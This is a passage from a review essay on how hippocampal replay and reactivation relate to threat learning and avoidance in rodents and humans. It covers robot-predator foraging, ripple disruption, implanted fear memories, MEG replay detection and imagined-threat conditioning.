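*Hippocampal representations differentiate reactive and anticipatory responses during foraging under threat* (2026) compares pauses that ended in an abort with pauses after which the rat carried on to the feeder. This is a tighter comparison than one between aborts and ordinary laps, which differ in many ways besides what the rat may be thinking about. Damphousse, Calvin and Redish reanalysed data from the same six rats and added eight new ones. Hippocampal activity represented the area around the attack line more strongly during pauses that ended in an abort. The difference seemed to begin on the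 way out, before the rat stopped, but the evidence there was weaker, and an overall test across the regions of the track found no significant effect.

The journal eLife published this preprint, unrevised, with three reviews. All three reviewers liked the task, and one called the comparison between pauses the study's major strength. A second also found the comparison compelling, but thought the differences were fairly small and the analysis did too little to rule out effects of speed and path. For example, the analysis treats the track as a line, so it can't show whether rats that carried on were staying close to the wall opposite the robot. Another reviewer objected to words such as "guide" and "bias" because the data are only correlational.

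Rats' place cells continued to represent the attack zone more while the rats fled an actual attack than while they returned from an abort. Damphousse and colleagues interpreted this as continued processing of an immediate threat. The third reviewer objected that flights always began beyond the attack line and aborts always began before it, so the cells may have reflected only the rat's location.

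The rats' position could also confound the result about pauses, and a reviewer asked where they stopped. *Place and behavioral modulation of hippocampal neurons during immobility* (2026) reports that place cells keep signalling an animal's current location when it stands still, firing about 4 spikes a second inside the cell's field compared with 13 during running. If rats tended to stop closer to the attack line before aborting, their cells would represent that area more even if the rats weren't anticipating anything. The result is promising but hard to rely on until someone compares pauses at matched positions and speeds.

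### What diazepam did

Calvin and colleagues also gave diazepam, a common anti-anxiety drug, to five other rats on alternate attack days. On the drug, these rats ran more laps, paused less on the track and made fewer mid-track aborts. The drug also severely weakened their ripples and slowed their theta rhythm from about eight cycles a second to six. Calvin and colleagues raise the possibility that diazepam reduces anxiety partly by interfering with the hippocampus's ability to represent a threat.

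Their data can't test this directly, because the electrodes in these five rats could not isolate the single-cell activity needed for decoding. Some of the behaviour also fits this explanation poorly. After an attack, the rats hesitated longer in the nest with or without the drug. Ripples occur mainly when a rat is still, as in the nest, so if they caused this hesitation, weaker ripples should have reduced it. Diazepam also reduced pauses on the return journey, which was never dangerous, and cut aborts to below their level on days when the robot did not attack. It may have made the rats less inclined to stop or turn for any reason.

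### A maze where replay had no favourite

If rats replay dangerous paths in order to avoid them, they should do so when choosing between a dangerous path and a safe one. Ormond and colleagues recorded four rats in a maze that repeatedly offered this choice. After a small food reward, each rat came to a junction with three arms, all leading to a larger reward. The researchers first noted which arm the rat liked least, then made that arm safe and delivered shocks to the eyelids in the other two, so that any later preference for the safe arm had to be new. All four rats learned to choose the safe arm, and in the final stage they made only one wrong choice in total.

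Ormond and colleagues detected 98 replays after the shocks began, compared with four before. The replays did not significantly favor the safe arm or the shock arms, nor the arm the rat had just used or the one it would choose next. Most occurred at the main reward site, where the rat waited behind a closed door for ten seconds between trials, and very few occurred at the junction. Place cells that had changed their firing during learning contributed more to replay than cells that had not. Ormond and colleagues think replay mainly helped store the revised map.

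A few events look like deliberation. One rat twice replayed a path up a shock arm and then took the safe arm. Another twice replayed a shock arm and then the safe arm, but the researchers had left only one arm open, so the rat had no choice to make.

This result counts against the idea that rats generally replay a danger just before avoiding it, but it doesn't refute Wu and colleagues' finding. With fewer than a hundred replays, the analysis could easily miss a bias of ten percentage points. It also pooled all the trials after the shocks began. Under the gain-times-need rule, replay of the shock arms should be most useful early on and fade once the rat knows which arm is safe, so pooling early and late trials could hide it. Ormond and colleagues also counted only events with a ripple, so at the junction they could have missed ripple-free replays of the kind Widloski and Foster recorded.

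A more awkward problem with planning as an explanation is that it could fit a bias towards either the safe arm or the shock arms. Ormond and colleagues note that other studies have linked replay both to paths that animals then take and to paths that they then avoid, so they could not say in advance which bias to expect. For this reason they don't rule planning out. A testable planning account would have to specify when a rat should replay the danger and when it should replay the way round it. Mattar and Daw's rule is one attempt to do that.

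### Old dangers in familiar places

In all of these experiments, the evidence for threat-related activity comes from rats that had already met the threat, in a place they knew. This is the first of the four degrees of novelty, a known harm in its known place. The robot experiment goes slightly beyond this, since the new place fields appeared ahead of where the rats had been when the robot attacked, but the rats had run through that part many times.

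A test of the second degree could use a similar apparatus. Experimenters could shock a rat at one end of a track, open a side entrance it had never used, and check whether it replays the new route to the shock zone before it has had a chance to take that route. They could also move the robot to a new bay overnight. If the rat's brain activity in the nest then combined the attacking robot with its new position before any attack there, the rat would be representing an event it had never experienced.

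The timing of the recordings also makes it hard to say whether rats learn avoidance through replay. Wu and colleagues measured replay in rats that were already turning away from the shock zone, so the rats may have been recalling what they had learned from the shocks days or minutes earlier. It would be better evidence of learning if replay during the rest after the shock predicted which rats later avoided the zone, and how strongly, but a correlation across four rats would mean very little.

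## Animal experiments that block, alter or implant threat memories

Experimenters have blocked, altered and imitated offline activity to see whether this changes how animals respond to threats. Most of these experiments measure freezing, the stillness of a frightened rodent, so they provide evidence about fear and only sometimes about avoidance.

### Blocking activity after a shock

Liu, Hall and Wang (2024), in *Emerging many-to-one weighted mapping in hippocampus-amygdala network underlies memory formation*, studied how the hippocampus communicates with the amygdala, a region central to learned fear. They recorded from both in ten mice before, during and after shocks in a box. About 5% of the amygdala neurons fired strongly during the shocks and fired again just after hippocampal ripples in the sleep that followed. These neurons had not followed ripples in this way during sleep before the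 shocks.

Liu and colleagues then interrupted this sequence in other mice. After three shocks, the mice rested for two hours. In one group, each large ripple triggered a light that silenced the amygdala for 150 milliseconds, starting about 10 milliseconds after the equipment detected the ripple. In a second group, the light came about 160 milliseconds after detection, and a third group received no light. The seven mice in the first group later froze less in the box than the seven with delayed silencing or the eight with no silencing.

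This is stronger evidence than most ripple experiments provide, because the light targeted the amygdala rather than the hippocampus and the two silenced groups differed only in timing. It is less clear what the light blocked, since only about 12% of large ripples coincided with strong firing in the shock-related neurons and most of the silencing happened at other moments.

Offline activity also seems to help animals learn that a threat has passed. In *Closed-loop brain stimulation augments fear extinction in male rats* (Ordoñez Sierra, Pedraza and colleagues, 2023), rats learned that a cue predicted a shock, then met the cue twenty times a day without the shock. For an hour after each extinction session, five rats received an electrical pulse that cut short each ripple the equipment detected, while nine others received pulses at random times. The rats with disrupted ripples needed more sessions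 to lose their fear. They also froze more when they met the cue in a box that mixed features of the original shock box with new ones, but the two groups froze about equally after an unexpected new shock.

In a separate experiment, the same researchers stimulated a reward pathway in rats whenever a ripple occurred. These rats lost their fear in fewer extinction sessions than rats stimulated at other times or not at all, and they still froze less 25 days later. Three days of the same stimulation without extinction sessions had no detectable effect, though that comparison involved only five rats per group. The stimulation probably strengthened what the rats had just learned about safety, rather than weakening the fear directly.

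Blocking offline activity can therefore leave an animal less or more afraid, depending on what it has just learned. A treatment that suppressed all rehearsal after a fright might also slow recovery from it.

### A null result with food

In *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations*, Deceuninck and Kloosterman (2024) interrupted ripples in rats that were awake and working for food, and found no effect. They tested five rats in each of three maze tasks. In one task, a rat visited four arms of an eight-arm maze and then, within about a minute, had to find the other four. The rats made no errors on 68% of trials with interrupted ripples, 73% with delayed pulses and 72% with no pulses. Interrupting ripples did not reliably impair performance on the other two tasks, in which rats had to learn each day which four arms held food, or in what order to visit four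 arms.

These results need not conflict with the fear experiments. The food tasks tested memories from seconds or minutes earlier, whereas Liu's and Ordoñez Sierra's groups interrupted activity after training and tested memory later. Deceuninck and Kloosterman suggest that waking ripples affect memory over more than an hour. Their rats also already knew the rules of each task when the interruptions began, unlike the rats in the W-shaped maze.

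The method may not have blocked all replay. Detecting a ripple took about 37 milliseconds, by which time a third of a typical long ripple or more than half of a short one had passed. Missed replay can't be the whole explanation, because the group had earlier impaired rats' memory for highly rewarded places by applying the same kind of pulse after learning.

The null result counts more against the idea that rats use replay to plan their next move. If a rat needed a ripple to choose the next arm, it should have made more mistakes without one. This gives some reason to doubt that Wu and colleagues' rats turned back because they had just replayed the path to the shock. However, the experiment could have missed a drop of ten percentage points, and a practised search for food may differ from avoiding a recent threat. Interrupting ripples as a rat approaches a shock zone would test directly whether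 replay makes it turn back.

### How fear spread to an earlier, harmless place

In the experiments described so far, the animals learned about a cue or place that had been paired with a shock. In *Offline ensemble co-reactivation links memories across days*, Zaki, Pennington and colleagues (2024) tested whether fear could later spread to a place where the animals had never been shocked. Mice explored a neutral box for ten minutes. Two days later they received three shocks in a different box, either weak (0.25 milliamps) or strong (1.5 milliamps). Over the next three days the researchers measured freezing in the shock box, the neutral box and a completely new box.

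The twelve mice that had received strong shocks froze more in the neutral box than in the new one, but the ten that had received weak shocks did not. A badly frightened mouse might freeze anywhere unfamiliar, but that would not make it freeze more in the neutral box, which it had already explored safely, than in the new one. Among the strongly shocked mice, those that froze more in the shock box also tended to show a larger difference in freezing between the neutral and new boxes.

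The fear spread only to boxes the mice had visited before the shocks. Mice that visited the neutral box two days after the shocks froze no more there than in a new box. In further tests, fear spread to boxes the mice had visited up to seven days before the shock.

To test whether the link formed after the shocks, Zaki and colleagues gave mice a drug that silenced modified hippocampal neurons. The first dose came about three minutes after the mice left the shock box, and repeated doses kept the neurons silent for roughly 12 hours. These mice still feared the shock box, but they no longer feared the neutral box more than a new one. The spread of fear to the neutral box therefore depended on hippocampal activity after the shocks.

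Imaging showed that during the hour after a strong shock, neurons that had been active in the neutral box joined in bursts of hippocampal activity, especially often together with neurons that had been active in both boxes. This pattern was absent after a weak shock. It appeared while the mice were awake but not during sleep, although that comparison rests on nine mice. The imaging was too slow to show whether the neurons fired in sequence, so it can establish reactivation but not replay. The drug also suppressed every other kind of hippocampal activity, so its effect doesn't prove that the joint bursts caused the fear.

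Twelve hours of hippocampal silencing spared the fear of the shock box, which is odd because Liu and colleagues weakened such fear with brief interruptions of the amygdala. The amygdala may be able to store this fear without further help from the hippocampus, or the strong shocks may have made the memory harder to disrupt. Neither experiment was designed to decide between these explanations.

### Useful inference or over-avoidance?

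Zaki and colleagues argue that the spread could be useful when a harm is severe and its source unclear. For example, an animal that falls ill hours after a meal has good reason to suspect the food. The cause of a harm comes before it, which fits the backwards direction of the spread.

The effect of shock severity is also consistent with this explanation. If a safe visit to a place is worth 1 to a mouse and a harmful visit is worth −200, the mouse should stay away when it puts the chance of harm above about 0.5%. If a harmful visit is worth only −10, the threshold rises to about 9%. A weak suspicion can therefore justify avoidance after a strong shock but not after a weak one.

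But this doesn't explain why the mice feared the neutral box more than the new one, when they had already spent ten safe minutes in the neutral box and none in the new one. The neutral box had nothing to do with the shocks, so the extra fear was a mistake in this experiment. Whether it would be a mistake in the wild depends on how often a place visited days earlier causes harm, which is probably rare for most dangers other than food and infection.

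The mistake could also be hard to correct if the mice stayed out of the neutral box, as with the dogs that kept jumping. Zaki and colleagues raise a similar worry that therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder that exposes someone to reminders of the trauma may miss other things that have become linked to it. But their mice never had to choose where to go. Offering food in both the neutral box and a new one would test whether the extra freezing leads to over-avoidance.

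### Implanting a fear

Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013) deliberately created such a link in *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*. They used mice whose active neurons became sensitive to light only while a certain drug was absent from their food.

1. Off the drug, the mice explored box A. This labelled the neurons that were active there in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus.
2. The next day, back on the drug, the mice received shocks in box B while light switched on the neurons labelled in box A.
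3. On the following days, the mice went into box A and into a new box, C.

The mice froze in box A, where they had never received a shock, but not in box C. Mice that lacked the light-sensitive protein, or had it but received no light, did not freeze in box A.

Ramirez and colleagues also tested whether an implanted threat memory would make mice avoid a place. They labelled neurons that were active while mice explored one of two connected chambers, then switched those neurons on while the mice received shocks somewhere else. Back in the two chambers, the mice spent more of their time in the chamber where no neurons had been labelled, while control mice divided their time equally.

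Implanting a false fear did not work when the researchers labelled neurons in CA1, a neighbouring area of the hippocampus. Those mice neither froze in box A nor avoided the labelled chamber. One possible reason is that two different boxes activate many of the same CA1 neurons (an overlap of about 30%, against about 1% in the dentate gyrus). Where the false fear did take hold, it interfered with the real one, and the mice froze less in box B, where the shocks had actually happened.

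The mice in the false-memory experiment clearly learned something about box A, but what they experienced under the light is unknown. Ramirez and colleagues interpret the light as making the mice recall box A, which may be too simple. In *Optogenetic stimulation of memory-tagged neurons elicits endogenous patterns of neural activity*, Jou, Hurtado and colleagues (2023) found that stimulating labelled neurons also changed the firing of unlabelled CA1 neurons. The network produced its own response rather than copying the stimulated pattern.

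They also received real shocks. Vetere, Tran and colleagues (2019) replaced the shocks too in *Memory formation in the absence of experience*. They used light to stimulate the spot in the mouse's smell system that responds to acetophenone, a sweet-smelling chemical. In place of a shock, they stimulated a pathway that carries aversive signals to the ventral tegmental area, a region involved in learning from reward and punishment. Twelve mice received the two signals together, and eight received them separately. The paired group later avoided real acetophenone the first time they smelled it. Pairing the same artificial smell with stimulation of a rewarding pathway made other mice prefer acetophenone.

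In the terms of Sutton's Dyna, the experimenters supplied both the situation and the penalty, and the mouse learned from them in its ordinary way. Mice needed the amygdala to express the artificial memory, as they do for a natural one. Vetere and colleagues also report that activity across 18 brain regions was similar for real and artificial memories, with a correlation of 0.77. However, the correlation was 0.80 in mice that had received only the real or artificial smell, without anything unpleasant, so the 0.77 is weak evidence that the memories themselves were alike.

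Some unpleasant brain signals make an animal flee without teaching it to stay away. *Activation of basal forebrain-to-lateral habenula circuitry drives reflexive aversion* describes a different pathway whose stimulation made mice move away at once. For three days, the researchers stimulated it whenever mice were in the striped half of an arena. On the fourth day, without stimulation, the mice spent about half their time there. If imagined harm works by producing a signal in the brain, it matters which signal it produces.

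### Learning about something that isn't there

Rats can form similar links without light being delivered to their brains. *Mediated configural learning in rats* (Lin, Dumigan and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment by Peter Holland in which rats heard a tone before receiving food. The experimenter later paired the tone with a drug that made them ill. The rats then disliked the food, although it had never been paired with the illness. The usual explanation is that the tone brought the food to mind, so the memory of the food was active when the illness came. This is mediated learning, in which something absent but recalled gains a new association.

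A related procedure, sensory preconditioning, starts with two neutral cues. If a rat often meets a light together with a tone, and a shock later follows the tone alone, the rat will tend to fear the light too. Mediated learning can explain this if the tone reminds the rat of the light during shock training, and the rat learns to fear the light then. A rival explanation is chaining. The rat may learn nothing about the light during shock training, but at the test the light reminds it of the tone, which reminds it of the shock. In that case the rat works out the danger during the test, which is closer to planning than to learning by rehearsal.

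Lin and colleagues used a design that separates the two explanations. For half the rats the sounds swapped roles, and likewise the lights, but one version ran as follows:

1. For six days, eight rats met the left light together with a tone, and the right light together with a clicker.
2. For two days, a shock followed the tone, after a gap of 40 seconds. No shock followed the clicker.
3. At the test, the tone sounded with either the left light, as before, or the right light, which was a new combination.

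The rats moved less, a sign of fear, when the tone came with its original light than when it came with the wrong light (about 19 movements a minute against 23). If rats only chain memories at the test, both combinations should be equally frightening, because both contain the tone, which leads straight to the memory of the shock. Familiarity alone doesn't explain the difference, because the rats did not move less when the clicker came with its original light than when it came with the wrong one.

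In a second experiment, a shock followed each sound. The rats then feared the two original combinations more than the two swapped ones, even though the two lights had the same history as each other, as did the two sounds. Apparently each sound had brought back the memory of its whole original combination, and the rats had learned to fear that combination.

These are small differences in how much a few rats moved. Better evidence about timing comes from earlier work by Iordanova, Good and Honey, which Lin and colleagues also describe. In that earlier work, rats heard a tone in particular combinations of place and time of day, and later received shocks with that tone somewhere else. They then feared the combinations in which they had heard the tone. A drug that blocks changes in hippocampal connections abolished this selective fear when the researchers gave it during shock training, but had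 no effect when they gave it at the test. Chaining at the test can't easily explain this difference.

Chaining probably happens too. Ioannidou, Busquets-Garcia and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Substrates of Incidental Associations and Mediated Learning*, cite experiments in which switching off the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, during the test impaired animals' response to the indirect cue. Each explanation may be right for different tasks.

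They also describe a natural limit on this kind of learning. Animals need to encounter two cues together some number of times to link them, but after many more pairings the indirect fear disappears, possibly because the animals at first treat the cues as a single thing and later learn to tell them apart. In mice, THC, the main psychoactive compound in cannabis, interfered with this loss of fear. Zaki and colleagues found that fear spread to a neutral box their mice had visited only once. The same process might limit that spread, in which case mice that knew the box well should be less likely to fear it after a shock elsewhere.

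### How new were these harms?

The four degrees of novelty separate these designs fairly cleanly, except for the artificial memory.

| Experiment | What the animals feared or avoided | Source of the harm signal | Degree of novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | The box where they received shocks | Real shocks in that box | First |
| Zaki and colleagues | A box they had visited safely | Real shocks in another box | Second |
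| Ramirez and colleagues | A box or chamber they had visited safely | Real shocks elsewhere, with light | Second |
| Lin and colleagues | Combinations of light and sound | Real shocks after the sound alone | Second |
| Vetere and colleagues | A smell they had never met | Stimulation of an aversive pathway | Unclear |

Judged by how the mouse learned, Vetere and colleagues' result belongs with the first degree. The mouse didn't work out that acetophenone was dangerous; its brain received a smell signal and a harm signal together, much as it would have in ordinary training. The result looks the most novel when judged by the mouse's history, because the mouse had encountered neither the smell nor a shock. No animal in these experiments learned from a description or from watching another animal, and none inferred a new kind of harm.

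The two implanting experiments show that a brain can learn to avoid something through activity that experience did not produce, but they can't show that brains do this unaided. Ramirez and colleagues speculate that some human false memories form when a person recalls one thing while something emotional is happening, and mediated learning makes that more believable. In these cases, though, the shock or illness is real and happens during the learning. To learn from an invented threat, an animal would have to supply the harm signal itself. Zaki and colleagues' mice come closest, because they linked the neutral box to a shock after the shocks had stopped, but they had actually felt that shock.

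## Brain imaging of people deciding whether to avoid a danger

Researchers can rarely put electrodes in human brains, so they mostly use magnetoencephalography (MEG) to study replay in people. Sensors around the head pick up the faint magnetic fields that active neurons produce. MEG can track changes over hundredths of a second, which is fast enough for replay, but it can't follow single cells. Researchers can explain a task's rules to people and then test whether they avoid a danger by working out where it lies.

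### Detecting replay from outside the head

Wise, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based aversive learning in humans is supported by preferential task state reactivation*, used a typical procedure:

1. Each participant saw 14 everyday pictures, such as a key or a house, about 64 times each in random order.
2. A program called a classifier learned to recognise the pattern of brain activity that each picture evoked. The pictures had no link to any harm yet, so the classifier could not simply learn to detect fear.
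3. Participants then learned a map in which each picture stood for a location.
4. Later, while they planned a route with only a coloured square on the screen, the classifier estimated every hundredth of a second how closely their brain activity matched each picture.

A single match counts as reactivation, and matches in the order of the map count as replay, which researchers measure with a score called sequenceness. Eldar, Lièvre and colleagues (2020), in *The roles of online and offline replay in planning*, the experiment that Antonov and colleagues later modelled, calculated it roughly like this:

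S(Δ) = corr[A(t), B(t + Δ)] − corr[B(t), A(t + Δ)]

A(t) and B(t) are the classifier's estimates for two neighbouring pictures at time t, and Δ is a delay of up to 200 milliseconds. A positive score means A tends to come before B, which is forward replay, and a negative score means reverse replay. Because of the subtraction, a score of zero can mean either no replay or equal amounts of forward and reverse replay. Wise and colleagues' measure has the same limitation.

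### Planning a new route to avoid a shock

Twenty-eight people took part in Wise and colleagues' study, which used a map with four paths. Two of the paths led to separate end pictures, where participants saw whether the trial's outcome was a shock. After each block of 20 trials, they received three of these outcomes, chosen at random. The chance of a shock at each end drifted over time, so people had to keep track of which end was safer.

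The other two paths led to the same two ends. On 28% of trials, people chose between these paths, but the researchers never showed them the outcome and told them that any shocks would come after the whole task. People could therefore choose well only by knowing where each path led and applying what they had learned on the first two.

This is the second degree of novelty, a known harm reached by a new route. The participants knew well where the route started and ended, but the route itself had never led to harm. None of the other experiments in this section tests a greater degree of novelty, because their participants had already learned about the bad outcomes and what led to them.

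Wise and colleagues scored each person's choices on the hidden-outcome trials. A score of 0 meant the choices were random, and 1 meant they were as consistent with what the person had learned as their choices on ordinary trials. Across all participants and trials, brain activity during planning did not predict which end people would choose. But on hidden-outcome trials, people with higher scores showed more reactivation of the end they went on to choose (P = 0.007). This would be expected if people made the inference by calling that end to mind.

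The researchers found no such relation on ordinary trials, where people could rely on past outcomes. But the strength of the relation did not differ significantly between the two kinds of trial. It may be about equally strong on both, so the result doesn't show that reactivation matters more when people have to infer the danger.

People also replayed whole paths in the forward direction while planning, most strongly about 1.6 seconds into planning. They did not replay the path they chose more than the one they rejected, so they may have been reviewing the map rather than comparing options. Wise and colleagues had also told participants to think about the sequence, but doubt that this instruction explains such fast replay.

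Reverse replay was stronger after a shock than after a safe outcome. This could help people learn by linking the shock to the steps that led to it, much as a Dyna agent learns to avoid the hall door. However, reverse replay was no stronger for the path the person had just taken than for the other path, which had not led to that shock. The measure is also the difference between forward and reverse replay, so there may only have been less forward replay after shocks. To connect this replay with learning, researchers would need to show that people who replayed more after a shock were later better at avoiding the end point where it happened.

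People with higher inference scores tended to receive fewer shocks, but the relation was weak (r = −0.32, P = 0.09). With only 28 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.62 to just above zero. The correlation is also between shocks and people's choices, not their brain activity, so it isn't evidence that reactivation protected anyone.

### Replaying the danger before approaching it

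Jessica McFadyen, Yunzhe Liu and Raymond Dolan found that people replayed a danger more before approaching it than before avoiding it, according to Medical Xpress' *Replaying outcomes in the brain could predict whether we approach or avoid* (2023). If rehearsing a threat makes people avoid it, they should replay it more before avoiding it. Wu and colleagues' rats fit this prediction, since they replayed the path to the shock zone before turning back.

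The 25 participants learned two paths of three pictures each. At any one time, one path usually ended in a gain of points, which meant bonus money, and the other in a loss. On each trial, people could avoid both paths and take a guaranteed point, or approach and get one of the paths by chance. Suppose the good path is worth 6 points and the bad one −8. With a 70% chance of the good path, approaching is worth 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 8 = 1.8 points on average, more than the guaranteed point. With a 50% chance, it is worth −1, so avoiding is better.

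Before approaching, people tended to replay the path to the loss, and before avoiding, they tended to replay the path to the reward they were about to give up. McFadyen told Medical Xpress that this may be counterfactual thinking, which keeps the brain from forgetting the alternative outcomes. If so, replaying a danger doesn't necessarily make people avoid it, and the replay may even come after they have decided.

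The finding could also arise if replaying a danger discourages people from approaching it. Suppose 100 people lean towards approaching and replay the danger as a check, while another 100 lean towards avoiding and replay the reward. If the replay changes 20 minds in each group, 80 of the 100 people who finally approach will have replayed the danger. If it changes 60 minds in each group, only 40 of the 100 who approach will have. Replay pushes people away from their initial leaning in both cases, but the correlation between replay and choice reverses. Recordings of replay and choice alone therefore can't show what effect the replay had.

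### A predator game with the opposite result

*Representation of probabilistic outcomes during risky decision-making* (Castegnetti, Tzovara and colleagues, 2020) found that danger came to mind before avoidance, as the simple prediction implies. It analysed 21 people playing a computer game in which they could leave a safe square to collect a token, at the risk of waking a predator. They lost up to five tokens if it caught them. A classifier learned to distinguish their brain activity when they were caught from their activity when they brought a token back. Just after a new token appeared, their activity looked more like being caught if they then stayed put, and more like collecting the token if they went for it.

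This doesn't directly contradict McFadyen's result, because McFadyen's group looked for sequences of pictures, while Castegnetti and colleagues looked for a single outcome. With only two outcomes to tell apart, their classifier may have picked up a general feature such as unpleasantness rather than a memory of the predator. The difference also appeared within 200 milliseconds of the token, and Castegnetti and colleagues think people had probably already decided by then. A person could feel that one option is bad while running through the steps of another.

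The outcome people represented depended on how many tokens they could lose, but not detectably on how likely the predator was to wake. Someone calculating an average should use both. However, the game displayed the possible loss on the screen, while people had to learn from experience how often each predator woke. This difference could explain the result, so it doesn't clearly show that people focus on extreme outcomes.

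In *Excessive neural replay of aversive and uncertain options predicts human irrational decision-making*, Seow, McFadyen and colleagues (2024) had thirty people choose between a sure option and a gamble, each leading to paths that ended in a reward, a shock or nothing. While deciding, they replayed a path more strongly when its outcome was worse and when they were less certain of getting it. Both tendencies were stronger on trials where they chose the option with the lower expected value, the study's definition of an irrational choice.

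Calling these choices irrational may be too harsh, because the calculation gives a level-3 shock as much weight as a level-3 reward. Someone who strongly dislikes shocks could look irrational while following their own preferences. An irrational choice could be either too cautious or too bold, so the study doesn't establish whether people replay a danger more before avoiding it. The link between replay and bad outcomes was stronger in people with more obsessive-compulsive tendencies. Excessive rehearsal may distort their choices, but finding a choice difficult may also lead people to replay its dangers more.

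Over-avoidance may not require rehearsal, since some of it may come from how people react to a cue before they imagine what could happen. In *Anxiety sensitivity and intolerance of uncertainty track distinct neurobehavioral dimensions of avoidance*, 58 adults with anxiety-related disorders and 77 without them saw a cue that predicted a shock and safe cues that resembled it to varying degrees. The researchers used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which is too slow to follow replay in detail, and separated people's reaction to the cue from a later period of mental simulation. In people with a disorder, the reaction in the anterior insula, a region that responds to threat, was more closely related to maladaptive avoidance.

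### Replay after the outcome

The timing of replay may explain some of the disagreement. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, found that before a choice, people replayed possible future paths more when planning was more useful. After learning the outcome, they instead replayed paths they had visited less in the recent past, which may help preserve their memory of those paths.

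Wise and colleagues found something similar. After an outcome, people reactivated the end of the path they had not chosen, whether or not they had earned a shock. This might have helped them reconsider that path, or just kept them from forgetting it. The two explanations are hard to separate because people visit a path less once they start avoiding it. Neither the timing nor the memory explanation resolves the conflict over McFadyen's result, because her group measured replay before the choice.

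Eldar and colleagues' experiment offers the best evidence here that replay is related to later behaviour. Its 40 participants moved between pictures to earn points, and they showed no sign of representing the next picture before they chose. The replay that made them less likely to repeat a move came after they saw where the move led. Antonov and colleagues try to explain this replay with their model. These changes of mind earned participants more points, but the relation between replay and later choice was very weak, with an average correlation of about 0.04 in size.

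People in this experiment also seemed to rehearse moves in advance. Before one two-minute rest, they learned new point values for the pictures. During the rest, they replayed moves they later chose in the next block, before they had tried those moves under the new values. This is closer to offline rehearsal than to planning with a choice on the screen. A similar experiment could tell people during a break that a familiar location had become dangerous, then test whether those who replayed the routes to it avoided it better on their first attempt.

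### Can MEG detect human replay reliably?

McFadyen told Medical Xpress that replay is hard to measure reliably even with machine learning. Kern, Nagel and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in replay detection by TDLM in post-encoding resting state*, show how serious the problem can be. They taught people how ten pictures were connected, then recorded their brain activity during eight minutes of rest. They looked for replay using temporally delayed linear modelling (TDLM), a common way of calculating sequenceness, and found none in the 21 people they analysed.

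To test whether their method could have missed replay, the researchers inserted artificial replay into recordings made before the same people had seen any of the pictures. The method detected nothing until they inserted about 80 events a minute, and it took about 130 a minute to pass a stricter test. Recordings from electrodes inside human brains suggest that ripples occur only about 1.5 to 4 times a minute during rest. Ripples may not correspond closely to what MEG detects, but their rate is far below the rate needed for detection.

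Earlier simulations had made the method look much more sensitive. When Kern and colleagues ran the same kind of simulation, generating both the brain activity and the replay by computer, the method could detect replay at 10 to 20 events a minute. But the artificial patterns were easier to tell apart than real ones, and the simulated background lacked the brain's rhythms. With real brain activity, their classifier identified the picture a person was looking at about 42% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, and a remembered picture is probably harder to identify.

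Links between replay and behaviour were even harder to detect. Sequenceness varied between people without any inserted replay, and by more than the researchers' inserted replay changed it. They estimated that a study would need about 160 participants to reliably detect a link between replay and memory performance, even if replay were implausibly frequent and the link very strong. The decision-making studies described above had between 21 and 40 participants.

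This criticism applies less to most of these studies, because they looked for replay during a few seconds of planning or feedback, when it may be much more frequent than over eight minutes of rest. Kern and colleagues recommend such short windows, and had earlier found replay in the same participants while they were recalling the pictures. Results that relate people's replay to their traits or abilities deserve more doubt. For example, Eldar and colleagues found that less flexible decision-makers replayed familiar moves more during rest, a result that relies on both a resting period and a comparison between people. Wise and colleagues' main result also compares people, but it concerns reactivation rather than sequenceness, so Kern's simulations don't test it directly.

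Raymond Dolan co-authored all the MEG studies of choice described here, as well as Kern and colleagues' critique. The findings would be more convincing if an unconnected group replicated them, especially where the direction of replay is in dispute.

A physical sign of replay that doesn't depend on a classifier would also help check the MEG results. In *Constricted pupil states index neural replay during wakeful rest in humans*, Dash, Claudino and colleagues (2026) recorded 25 people as they alternated between practising a sequence of movements and resting. Replay during the rests tended to occur while their pupils were small or shrinking. In animals, ripples are also more frequent when the pupils are constricted, which supports the idea that MEG is detecting something real. Pupil size may be harder to use as a check in experiments on threat, because fear widens the pupils.

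## Experiments and therapies in which people imagine a threat

In the imaging studies, researchers could only observe what people replayed and relate it to their choices. In other experiments, psychologists tell people what to imagine. They can't check what each participant pictures, but they decide who rehearses a threat, so a later difference in behaviour is more likely to come from the rehearsal than from an anxious temperament.

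In some of these experiments, people imagine a harmless cue while they receive a real shock, and in others they imagine the harm itself. Only the second kind can show whether people learn from a harm that isn't happening.

### A real shock during an imagined cue

In *Fear in the Theater of the Mind*, Burleigh, Jiang and Greening (2022) used two striped patterns that differed only in tilt. On each trial of their first experiment, a recorded voice told 33 people to look at one of the patterns or to imagine it for four seconds. In one phase, people received a mild shock on half the trials on which they imagined the "danger" pattern, but none when they imagined the safe pattern or looked at either one. They reported more fear, and sweated more, when they imagined the danger pattern than when they imagined the safe one. They also reported more fear when they looked at the danger pattern, but did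 not sweat more.

Because the voice named the pattern on every trial, people might have learned to fear the words. Burleigh and colleagues therefore ran two more experiments in which the voice spoke only before people imagined a pattern. In the first, they paired the shock with a pattern on the screen for 27 people, who then also reported fear when they imagined that pattern but did not reliably sweat more. In the second, they paired the shock with an imagined pattern for 26 other people, who then both reported fear and sweated more when they saw that pattern on the screen.

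Burleigh and Greening (2023), in *Fear in the mind's eye*, then scanned people during the same task and analysed the fear reports and sweating of 27 of them. The right anterior insula was more active for the danger pattern than for the safe one, both when people imagined the patterns and when they looked at them. Sweating again did not spread from the imagined pattern to the real one. Reported fear spread in all three tests of this effect, but sweating spread in only one.

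This resembles mediated learning in rats. Someone thinking about home during a car crash might become uneasy about home in the same way. But the shock in these experiments was real, and people could have worked out that "left-tilted means shock" without picturing anything.

### Learning from an imagined harm

*Aversive Imagery Causes De Novo Fear Conditioning* (Mueller, Sperl and Panitz, 2019) reports two experiments, with 45 and 41 people, that used imagery instead of a real shock. Participants first practised imagining something unpleasant when they saw one visual cue, something neutral for a second and nothing for a third. The unpleasant event was stepping on a thumbtack in the first experiment and an electric shock in the second, according to *A review on mental imagery in fear conditioning research* (Mertens, Krypotos and Engelhard, 2020). Each cue was then paired with a different neutral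 face, appearing at the end of the face's presentation.

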